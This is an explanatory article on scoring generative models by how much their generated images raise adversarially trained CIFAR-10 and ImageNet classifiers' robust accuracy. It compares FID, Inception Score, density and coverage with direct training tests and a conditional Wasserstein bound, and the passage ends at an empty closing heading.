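# Scoring Generative Models by How Much Their Samples Improve Classifier Robustness

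## What is being scored, and what are the usual scores?

Neural networks that classify photographs accurately can fail when someone alters a photograph too slightly for the eye to notice. The standard remedy is to train the network on altered images, but this takes more images than most datasets hold. Generative models, which learn from real images to produce new ones of the same kind, can make up some of the shortfall. A generative model used this way is a *generator*, and its output is a set of *generated images*. Finding the best of the many generators by trial is slow because it requires training a classifier on the output of each. Researchers therefore want a score that they can compute from the images alone and that predicts how much those images will help.

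### Small changes, wrong answers

An adversarial example is an input that an adversary has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Most work on the subject uses CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the adversary may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the adversary change all 3,072 of an image's colour values at once, each up or down by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the usual budget in that norm is about 0.5.

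A classifier's *clean accuracy* is its accuracy on unmodified real test images. Its *robust accuracy* is its accuracy on the same images after an adversary has perturbed each one within the budget. Robust accuracy can be much lower. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the unmodified test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a simple one-step attack with a budget much larger than 8/255.

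### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning problem. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the network is on an image x with label y. Mądry and colleagues put a maximization inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

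The adversary solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss the most, and the trainer solves the outer problem by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the budget and computes how the loss changes with each colour value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back into the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both measured on the 0–255 colour scale. The trainer then updates the network's weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary training image, and repeats the process for the next batch.

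Their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, to 87.3%, and gave 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, so the network still misclassified more than half of the test images when they were attacked.

That 45.8% is also an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. A weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. For example, when a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

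*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that does not vanish when the classifier is overconfident. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

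Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. In all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The network of Mądry and colleagues held up comparatively well, at 44.04%. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists robust accuracy as measured by AutoAttack, and it covered more than 120 defence models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, and its figures are upper bounds on a model's true robust accuracy.

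### Why robustness takes more data

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 falls short largely because of overfitting. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that a network could fit the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training set. Its clean accuracy on test images was about 87%, so the generalization failure was mostly in robustness.

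They also proved that such a gap can arise for purely statistical reasons. In their simplest model, the data form two spherical clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ (here θ is a point in space, not the network's weights). The coordinates of θ are typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is then enough to train a linear classifier with at most 1% ordinary error.

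One example is generally too few against an ℓ∞ adversary, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the classifier's weights are the average of n examples, after flipping the signs of the examples in one class. Each weight then carries noise of size about d^(1/4)/√n. An adversary who shifts all d coordinates by ε in the worst direction can use this noise to move the classifier's output by about ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n. The typical margin of a correct answer is about d, so the shift stays below the margin only if n exceeds roughly ε²√d.

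No algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues showed that any learning method given fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error near one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, but the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, and photographs don't follow the Gaussian distributions it assumes.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second data model, with nearly binary features like the black and white pixels of MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues found that a simple thresholding step lets robust learning succeed with as few samples as ordinary learning. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this literature, reports that for Gaussian mixtures, robust learning needs at least as many samples as ordinary learning to generalize equally well.

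Training on more real photographs improves robust accuracy. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites a model that reached 65.87% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with extra images from a large web collection and 57.14% without them. The collection's owners have withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.

### New images from the same 50,000

Gowal and colleagues argue that a generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can improve robustness, even though it adds no new photographs. In their account, adversarial training makes poor use of those images and can learn more from them when given fresh samples from roughly the same distribution. The usual ways of enlarging a dataset, such as cropping, flipping or blending training images, do not provide such samples because the results stay close to the originals.

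They checked this by taking 10,000 images from each source and finding each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same source. They measured Euclidean distance between features from a neural network, which they admit is inaccurate. Of the images that *mixup* produces by blending training pictures, 90.34% had their nearest neighbour in the training set and 3.91% in the test set. For images from a diffusion model, the shares were 29.29% and 29.17%, so they were about as close to the test images, which the model had never seen, as to the training images. Both shares are not far from the third that an ideal generator would give.

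Most of the generators compared belong to two families. One is the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The first turns random numbers into images, and the second, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. StyleGAN and BigGAN are well-known examples. GAN training may fail to converge, and some GANs produce only a few kinds of image, a fault known as mode collapse.

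A *diffusion model* trains on real images to which random noise is gradually added, and learns to remove that noise a little at a time. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Papers in this literature repeatedly use a version called the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which is slow to generate images. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) used 250 steps per image and took 23.8 hours to generate a million CIFAR-10-sized images on a small cluster of graphics processors. A third family, variational autoencoders, compresses images into a short code and learns to decode random codes into new images.

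A classifier needs labels as well as images. A *class-conditional* generator takes a class as input, so each image arrives with its label. An *unconditional* generator returns an image and nothing else, and a separate classifier then has to supply a *pseudo-label*. That classifier need not be robust. The procedure of Gowal and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training set.
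2. Draw images from the generator and label them with the classifier.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of the real and the generated images.

Sehwag and colleagues' labeller scored 99.0% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Better labellers give better results, but a poor one can still help. Gowal and colleagues used a labeller that was right only 74.47% of the time and obtained 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with an average of 54.44% for the same network design without generated images.

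### Scoring the images themselves

The usual scores for generative models measure how well generated images match real ones. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) separates two parts of this match. *Fidelity* is how closely generated images resemble real ones, and *diversity* is how fully they cover the variety of real ones.

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because shifting a picture by one pixel can change many pixel values while leaving it looking the same. Most scores therefore compare features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image while classifying it. The usual network is Inception, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

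**Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** is the most widely used score. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it as a more consistent alternative to the older Inception Score. It fits one Gaussian to the features of the real images, with mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, and another to those of the generated images, with mean μ_g and covariance Σ_g, and measures the distance between the two:

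$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower score is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A generator with the correct standard deviation and a mean of √2 would also score 2, even though only its mean is wrong.

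FID tends to agree with human judgement, which explains much of its popularity. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) lists its weaknesses. FID assumes that image features are Gaussian, which they may not be. Small samples inflate the score, so a reliable score usually takes more than 50,000 images. Software libraries resize images differently, which alone can shift the score considerably. A small difference between FIDs from two papers may therefore mean nothing.

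**Inception Score** looks only at generated images. The Inception network assigns each image a probability for every ImageNet class, and the score compares these probabilities with their average over all the generated images:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(t\mid x)\,\|\,p(t))\big]\Big)$$

Here t is the class, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is high when the network classifies each image with high confidence and the images are spread over many classes. The score does not measure variety within a class, so, as Borji notes, a model that has memorized one picture for each ImageNet class gets a high score.

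**Nearest-neighbour distance**, as Sehwag and colleagues compute it, is the average distance from each generated image to the closest real image, measured in raw pixels. It has the same problem with pixel shifts, and a generator that copied the real images exactly would get the best possible score, zero, while contributing nothing new.

Naeem and colleagues proposed **density and coverage** to measure fidelity and diversity separately. Both metrics use a sphere around each of N real images in feature space that reaches to that image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Density is the number of spheres containing each of the M generated images, summed over those images and divided by kM. Coverage is the share of the N spheres that contain at least one generated image. If the generated images come from the real distribution, density averages 1, and coverage approaches 1 − 1/2^k in large samples,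 or about 0.97 for the recommended k = 5.

A toy case on a line shows how density and coverage behave. Suppose the real points are at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k = 1. The spheres around the first three have radius 1, while the one around 10 has radius 8, because its nearest neighbour is at 2. A generator that only produces 1.5 lands in two spheres each time. Its density is 2, above the value for a perfect match, and its coverage is 0.5, so its output is typical but has little variety. A generator that only produces 5, where there are no real points nearby, still lands inside the big sphere around 10. Its density is 1, the same as a perfect generator would get on average.

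Density was designed to be less influenced by outliers like the point at 10, and it is less influenced than earlier scores. But *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) includes an example in which an outlier still distorts density, and proposes limiting the size of the spheres. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) found density heavily biased at 10,000 samples or fewer, and *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found it unreliable as the number of samples grows. In one test in the 2023 paper, coverage failed to reflect an increase in the diversity of the generated samples and stayed at 1.

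Inception Score uses only the generated images, and the rest of these scores compare generated images with real ones. None of them involves an adversary or a classifier trained on the generated images, and none uses the images' labels. Shuffling the labels of a million generated images would therefore leave every score unchanged, although a classifier trained on the shuffled set would learn nothing useful. Borji describes a class-by-class version of FID that would detect the shuffling, but it also compares only features.

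Images closer to the real distribution ought to be better training material, so a good match might still be a reasonable proxy for usefulness. Sehwag and colleagues list an FID of 2.92 on CIFAR-10 for StyleGAN and 3.17 for a DDPM. Will two generators with such similar FIDs help robust training equally?

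## How is a generator's usefulness for robust training measured directly?

The surest way to measure how useful each generator is for robust training is to train a classifier on its images and test that classifier on adversarially perturbed real images. Researchers first developed this method for ordinary classification, and their results gave some reason to distrust FID.

### Train on generated images, test on real ones

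Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every training image in ImageNet with a generated image of the same class. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on these generated images and measured its accuracy on real validation images, which they call the *Classification Accuracy Score* (CAS). If the generator has learned the real distribution, this accuracy should match that of a network trained on the real images, so a lower score points to a flaw in the generator. Unlike FID, CAS also depends on the labels, so shuffling them would reduce it to about 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing on ImageNet.

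One experiment compared BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs of the time, with VQ-VAE-2, a variational autoencoder. BigGAN-deep has a setting called truncation, which redraws any random input that falls too far from the middle of its range. Low truncation values give more typical images but less variety.

| Training images (256×256) | Top-1 accuracy on real images | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
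| Real | 73.09% | 2.47 | 331.83 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 38.05 | 43.44 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.65% | 11.78 | 109.39 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.07% | 7.42 | 214.64 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.11% | 20.75 | 339.06 |

Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first guess is right, fell by 30.4 percentage points with the best BigGAN-deep images, a relative drop of 41.6%. With VQ-VAE-2 images, it fell by only 18.3 points, although VQ-VAE-2's FID was more than three times as high. The paper's abstract gives the top-1 drop for BigGAN-deep as 27.9%, but that is the relative drop in top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the classifier's five best guesses.

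At 128×128 pixels, an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece, beat BigGAN-deep by 13.4 points despite a worse FID (46.05 against 4.22). GANs did better on CIFAR-10, where two scored 71.87% and 76.35%, while two autoregressive models scored 64.02% and 74.26%.

Inception Score was a very poor predictor of how useful generated images were for training a classifier. At a truncation of 0.2, generated images had a higher Inception Score than real ones, but a classifier trained on the generated images was only about 5% accurate. The score does not measure variety within a class, which low truncation removes.

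The evidence against FID is more mixed. Across the BigGAN-deep settings, its correlation with top-1 accuracy was 0.16. Because a lower FID is better, a useful score would show a strongly negative correlation. But FID and accuracy both improved as truncation rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Above 1.0, FID worsened, reaching 28.67 at a truncation of 2.0, while accuracy stayed above 40%. So FID did reflect the lack of variety at low truncation, but the atypical images at high truncation worsened FID far more than they hurt the classifier's accuracy.

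FID did worse at comparing different kinds of generator. Ravuri and Vinyals passed the real ImageNet images through VQ-VAE-2's encoder and decoder, which returned nearly identical copies. A classifier trained on the copies reached 69.90% accuracy, while one trained on images from BigGAN-deep at a truncation of 1.0 reached 39.07%. Yet the copies' FID, 8.69, was slightly worse than that of the BigGAN-deep images.

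CAS can also show which classes a generator models poorly. Classifiers trained on BigGAN-deep images recognized none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas in the validation set. FID pools all the classes into one number, so it can't show which ones failed.

Newer generators have closed most of the gap to real images. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues, 2023) reports a CAS of 69.24% on ImageNet for a fine-tuned version of Imagen, a large text-to-image diffusion model. Imagen had already been trained on a larger collection of images, so some of that score may come from outside data. An earlier diffusion model trained on ImageNet alone reached 63.02%. On CIFAR-10, *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports scores of 89.2% to 91.6% for three diffusion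 models, compared with 92.5% for real images.

Azizi and colleagues also found FID and CAS "highly correlated" when they varied Imagen's sampling settings. Both were best at the same guidance weight, which controls how strongly the sampler pushes an image towards its class. This differs from the BigGAN-deep result, so how useful FID is for tuning a single generator seems to depend on the generator and the setting being varied.

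### Replacing real images or adding to them

To measure usefulness for robust training, researchers train the classifier adversarially and attack the real test images. They do this in two ways:

- *Transferred robust accuracy* is the robust accuracy on real test images of a classifier trained only on generated images.
- *Gain* is the rise in robust accuracy when the trainer adds generated images to the real training set.

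Transferred robust accuracy and gain can disagree. A generator that returned perfect copies of its training images would match real data on transferred robust accuracy, but its gain would be zero. A generator that never produced trucks would have poor transferred robust accuracy, because its classifier would be trained without trucks. It could still give a gain on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes when its samples were added to real images that included trucks.

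Ravuri and Vinyals saw such a reversal in ordinary training. They enlarged the ImageNet training set by 25%, 50% or 100% with generated images. The varied BigGAN-deep images that had done best on CAS lowered accuracy, while some of the least varied ones raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 points. VQ-VAE-2 had beaten BigGAN-deep on CAS but did worse here. Ravuri and Vinyals suggest that added images must differ from the real ones, but that poor quality can cancel the benefit.

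The three diffusion models from 2025 ranked in the same order under both protocols, but adding real images to the generated training data narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 2.4 points to 0.5 (95.4% and 94.9%). Gain is more relevant to someone who already has a training set, but it may take more runs to separate similar generators. Transferred robust accuracy shows a generator's faults more clearly because no real images make up for them.

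Sehwag and colleagues ranked seven generators by transferred robust accuracy. The best was a DDPM: a ResNet-18 classifier trained on a million of its images reached 53.1%, compared with 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real training images. Generated images can therefore be better training material than the real images the generator was trained on, at least when there are twenty times as many.

### Training on a mixture

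To measure gain on CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Draw ten million images from each generator. StyleGAN supplies a class with each image, and a separate classifier labels the DDPM images.
2. Fill each training batch with equal numbers of real and generated images.
3. Perturb every image in the batch with a ten-step PGD attack.
4. Compute the average loss on the real and generated images separately, combine the two with a weight γ, and update the network.
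5. After 200 passes through the real training set, run AutoAttack on the real test images.

The combined loss is

$$L = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[L_{\text{adv}}\big] + (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[L_{\text{adv}}\big]$$

where L_adv is the loss on a perturbed image. Setting γ to 1 ignores the generated images, and setting it to 0 ignores the real ones. Sehwag and colleagues tried ten values with DDPM images and a ResNet-18, and γ = 0.4 gave the highest clean and robust accuracy.

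With equal numbers in each batch, this weight makes a generated image count 1.5 times as much as a real one. Over 200 passes through 50,000 real images, the network also trains on ten million generated ones, so it sees each real image 200 times and each generated image about once. Training takes twice as long as it would on real images alone, regardless of how many generated images are available.

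Training with DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a wide residual network with 46 million weights from 53.1% to 60.6%, and that of a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights from 48.7% to 55.7%. The ResNet-18 was then more robust than a network sixteen times its size trained without generated images (53.4%).

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so part of such a gain could come from attacks that fail. Sehwag and colleagues therefore also used *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A clear enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation within a certain ℓ2 budget can change the answer. At a budget of 110/255, the share of test images classified correctly with this guarantee rose from 58.6% under an earlier method to 66.2% with generated images. This is evidence that the gain is real, but it does not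 compare one generator with another.

### A large gap on one dataset out of three

Sehwag and colleagues then compared DDPMs with a leading GAN on each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. One of the GANs, StyleFormer, is built on the transformer architecture. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which they sorted into four classes by sex and by whether the person is smiling. They shrank the ImageNet images to 64×64 pixels. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA and 2/255 for ImageNet.

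| Dataset | Source of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 84.9% | 53.1% | – |
| | StyleGAN | 86.0% | 52.5% | −0.6 |
| | DDPM | 87.0% | 60.6% | +7.5 |
| CelebA | None | 82.4% | 60.2% | – |
| | StyleFormer | 84.1% | 63.1% | +2.9 |
| | DDPM | 84.8% | 63.4% | +3.2 |
| ImageNet | None | 54.8% | 28.1% | – |
| | BigGAN | 54.5% | 28.2% | +0.1 |
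| | DDPM | 55.1% | 28.4% | +0.3 |

On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN and the DDPM have nearly equal FIDs, with StyleGAN's slightly better. However, the DDPM's images raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points, while StyleGAN's lowered it slightly. StyleGAN's images did raise clean accuracy by 1.1 points, so they would have looked useful in a test without an adversary.

The DDPM led the GAN by 8.1 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.3 on CelebA and 0.2 on ImageNet. The two smaller leads could be due to chance. For comparison, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports spreads in robust accuracy of 0.03 to 0.20 points for its CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.02 to 0.44 points for its ImageNet ones. The DDPM came first on all three datasets, but that would happen one time in eight if each comparison were a coin toss.

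The ImageNet comparison was also uneven, because Sehwag and colleagues supplemented 1.2 million real images with a million from BigGAN but only 400,000 from DDPM. Generated images can help much more on ImageNet than these results suggest. Huang and colleagues added four million images from a newer diffusion model and raised robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 from 49.40% to 54.34% for one network and from 51.62% to 54.88% for another. They also used larger networks and started from weights pretrained on other images, so it is unclear how much of the larger gain comes from the generator.

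StyleGAN doesn't do poorly on every dataset. On AFHQ, a set of 15,000 photographs of animal faces, Sehwag and colleagues gained 2.2 points from StyleGAN images at a budget of 8/255. The gain was only 0.2 points at 4/255, where the classifier was already at 93.3%.

### Choices that can change a ranking

The mixing weight is one reason to be careful with the CIFAR-10 result, because Sehwag and colleagues chose γ = 0.4 using DDPM images, and StyleGAN might do better at another value. StyleGAN's negative gain is some evidence of this, since γ = 1 switches the generated images off and a well-chosen γ should therefore never leave a generator much below zero. However, the DDPM also leads without mixing. In transferred robust accuracy, where no real images are mixed in, StyleGAN reached 45.0% and the DDPM 53.1%, again a gap of 8.1 points.

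The size of a gain depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, DDPM images gave an improvement of 3.4 points over basic adversarial training and 1.2 points over the best earlier method at the same clean accuracy.

Whether generated images help can depend on how many are added. Azizi and colleagues added 1.2 million high-resolution generated images to ImageNet and raised a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by 1.73 points. When they added 10.8 million, accuracy fell 2.69 points below the baseline. Generated images of 64×64 pixels continued to help over the same range. Real images made up a tenth of the largest training set. Using equal numbers of real and generated images in each batch prevents this dilution.

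Classifiers trained on more generated images are usually also trained for longer, so the effect of the number of images is hard to isolate. Huang and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 63.35% robust accuracy with one million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million, but the run with 20 million also used six times as many epochs. Doubling the epochs with the same one million images gave 63.96%.

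Labels also affect the results, so comparing a conditional generator with an unconditional one partly compares how their images are labelled. Sehwag and colleagues tried three classifiers as labellers for the DDPM images. All three scored between 98.5% and 99.0% on real CIFAR-10 test images, but they gave different labels to up to 10% of the generated images, and the choice of labeller slightly changed the final accuracy. Some of the disputed images were so poor that a person would also struggle to label them. Relabelling every generator's images with one classifier would make the comparison more even, but it would discard the labels that a conditional generator supplies.

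Filtering gave the DDPM a small advantage. The 60.6% figure came from using the ten million DDPM images, out of fifteen million, that a trained network was least able to distinguish from real images under attack. Ten million DDPM images chosen at random gave 60.3%. The 0.3-point difference is very small compared with the gap on CIFAR-10, but it is as large as the DDPM's entire lead on CelebA. Discarding images with doubtful labels added another 0.1 points in a separate test.

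A stronger classifier may gain less from generated images. When Azizi and colleagues added 1.2 million generated images to ImageNet, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose by 1.78 points, while that of a larger network, already at 82.81%, rose by 0.29. Two generators whose scores differ clearly with a small network might therefore be hard to tell apart with a large one.

Generated images can make a classifier more robust to one type of attack and less robust to another. Huang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet against ℓ∞ perturbations. Adding generated images raised its robust accuracy by 3.3 points against ℓ∞ perturbations, but lowered it from 53.26% to 50.75% against ℓ2 perturbations with a budget of 2.0. On another network, the generated images raised robust accuracy in both norms.

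A fair comparison uses the same number of images from each generator, the same labelling and filtering rules, the same classifier and training length, and the same attack and perturbation budget. Each generator should get its own search for the mixing weight γ, because a single fixed value favours the generator it was tuned on. These searches should be equal in size and use images outside the test set. The generators should also have been trained on the same real images, which rules out comparing a fine-tuned Imagen with a model trained on ImageNet alone. Repeated runs show which differences are larger than the noise.

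### What a direct test costs

Training a classifier for every generator costs far more than computing FID. Ravuri and Vinyals estimated that one CAS measurement on ImageNet in 2019 cost roughly $15 for a ten-hour run on rented hardware, or $85 for a 45-minute run. Adversarial training multiplies the computation, because a ten-step attack computes ten gradients per image before the one that updates the network.

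Generating the images can also take a long time. Sehwag and colleagues sampled from the DDPM on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, which took 23.8 hours per million CIFAR-10-sized images. At that rate, the fifteen million images from which they selected would take about fifteen days, although they saved some of that time by using six million that other researchers had published. ImageNet images at 64×64 pixels took 26.1 hours per 100,000, about eleven times as long per image, so matching the million images from BigGAN would have taken almost eleven days. StyleGAN is much faster, so they used it to study training sets of up to ten million images.

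Images only have to be sampled once if the researchers release them. Huang and colleagues, for example, trained on sets of 1, 20 and 50 million CIFAR-10 images that another group had already generated. A new generator has no released images, so testing it directly requires both sampling and adversarial training.

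## When does robustness learned on generated images carry over to real ones?

A score that avoids a direct test has to measure some property of the images that affects how well robustness carries over. Sehwag and colleagues derived one candidate, a distance between real and generated images that takes their labels into account. They proved that a classifier's average robustness on the two kinds of image can't differ by more than this distance.

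### Average robustness and its three parts

In this theory, robustness is a distance instead of an accuracy. For each image x with label y, it is the distance to the nearest point x′ that the classifier h mislabels. *Average robustness* is the mean of this distance over a distribution D of labelled images:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

Here d can be any distance, such as the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of the change. An image the classifier already gets wrong contributes zero. Unlike robust accuracy, average robustness doesn't use a perturbation budget.

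Let D now stand for the real distribution and D̃ for the *proxy distribution*, the distribution of labelled generated images that stands in for it. Suppose someone trains h on a set S drawn from D̃. Its average robustness on real images is then a sum of three parts:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)}_{\text{training robustness}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)}_{\text{generalization}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)}_{\text{distribution shift}}$$

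If average robustness is 1.0 on the training images, 0.8 on fresh images from the same generator and 0.7 on real images, the classifier loses 0.2 through imperfect generalization and 0.1 through distribution shift. Sehwag and colleagues call the expected sizes of these two changes the *generalization penalty* and the *distribution-shift penalty*. Subtracting both from the expected training robustness gives a lower limit for the expected robustness on real images.

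Training on real photographs involves no distribution shift, but there are so few of them that the generalization penalty is large. A generator introduces a distribution shift but can supply as many new images as the trainer wants, which reduces the penalty. This trade-off can explain why training on a million DDPM images produced a more robust classifier than training on 50,000 real ones.

### A distance that uses the labels

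The *conditional Wasserstein distance* (cwd) limits the distribution-shift penalty. To compute it for one class, pair the real images of that class with generated images of the same class so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Then average the result over the classes, weighted by how common each one is:

$$\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,g)\sim J}\,d(x,g)\Big]$$

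J ranges over all the ways to pair real images x of class y with generated images g of that class. Suppose the images are points on a line, with real cats at 0 and 2 and generated cats at 1 and 3. If we pair 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, the paired images are 1 apart on average. The other pairing puts them 2 apart on average, so the distance for this class is the smaller value, 1.

The conditional Wasserstein distance would detect the label shuffling that the usual scores miss. Suppose all real cats are at 0 and all real dogs at 10, in equal numbers, and a generator reproduces these positions but labels its images at random. Half of its "cats" are then at 10, so half of the real cats are matched with images 10 units away. The same holds for dogs, so the distance is 5. A Wasserstein distance that ignored labels would be 0.

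Sehwag and colleagues' main theorem applies to any classifier h, provided that each class is equally common in both distributions:

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof takes five steps:

1. Pair each real image x with a generated image g of the same class, using the cheapest pairing.
2. Find the point x′ nearest to g that the classifier mislabels. Because x and g have the same label, the classifier's answer at x′ is also wrong for x.
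3. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to g plus the distance from g to x′. The nearest mislabelled point to x is therefore no further away than this sum.
4. Average over all pairs. The distances from x to g average to the conditional Wasserstein distance, and those from g to x′ average to Rob(h, D̃), so Rob(h, D) is at most the sum of the two.
5. Exchange the roles of the real and generated images to get the same inequality in the other direction.

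In the example with cats at 0, 1, 2 and 3, suppose the classifier answers "cat" for everything below 5. The real cats are 5 and 3 away from an error, which averages to 4. The generated cats are 4 and 2 away, which averages to 3. The difference of 1 equals the distance between the two sets.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, had already used a similar pairing argument for another purpose. They showed that no classifier can be very robust on images from a generator that takes many random numbers as input and changes the image only slightly when those numbers change slightly. They extended this limit to real images by adding the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions. Their distance ignores labels because they count any perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, even if the original answer was wrong. Sehwag and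 colleagues define robustness relative to the correct label, so they have to pair images within each class.

### Mixing in real images

If a share p of the training distribution is real and the rest is generated, the bound shrinks to (1 − p) · cwd. The proof pairs the real share with itself at zero distance, so only the generated share has to move.

Sehwag and colleagues note that p is usually very small, since generated images far outnumber real ones. With 50,000 real and ten million generated images, p is about 0.5% and the bound hardly changes. But their own training uses a mixing weight of 0.4, which makes p = 0.4 and lowers the bound by 40%. The network sees the real images repeatedly, so overfitting to them may cancel some of this benefit.

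### How tight is the bound?

No smaller bound can hold for every classifier and every pair of distributions. To show this, Sehwag and colleagues take any classifier and any real distribution, and move each image a fixed fraction of the way towards its nearest mislabelled point without changing its label. If the fraction is a quarter, each image is a quarter closer to an error, so average robustness falls by a quarter. The images have moved by that same amount on average, so the difference in robustness equals the distance between the original and shifted distributions.

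This construction makes the classifier more robust on real images than on generated ones, which is harmless. But it works from any starting distribution, so we can also start from the generated images and build a real distribution on which robustness is lower by the full distance between the two. Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some training method does much better than this worst case on average.

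They also checked the bound numerically on artificial data with ten classes, each a 128-dimensional Gaussian. They adversarially trained a four-layer network on these data, made proxy distributions by altering the mean and covariance of each class, and measured the network's average robustness on each proxy. They replaced the distance in the theorem with a variant called Wasserstein-2, which has an exact formula for Gaussians. FID applies the same formula, without the final square root, to image features. Wasserstein-2 is never smaller than the distance in the theorem, so it gives a looser bound. The change in robustness stayed below this looser bound.

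The theorem already guarantees this result, so the check adds little evidence. The network was also trained on the original data and tested on the proxies, whereas someone using a generator does the reverse.

### What the bound leaves open

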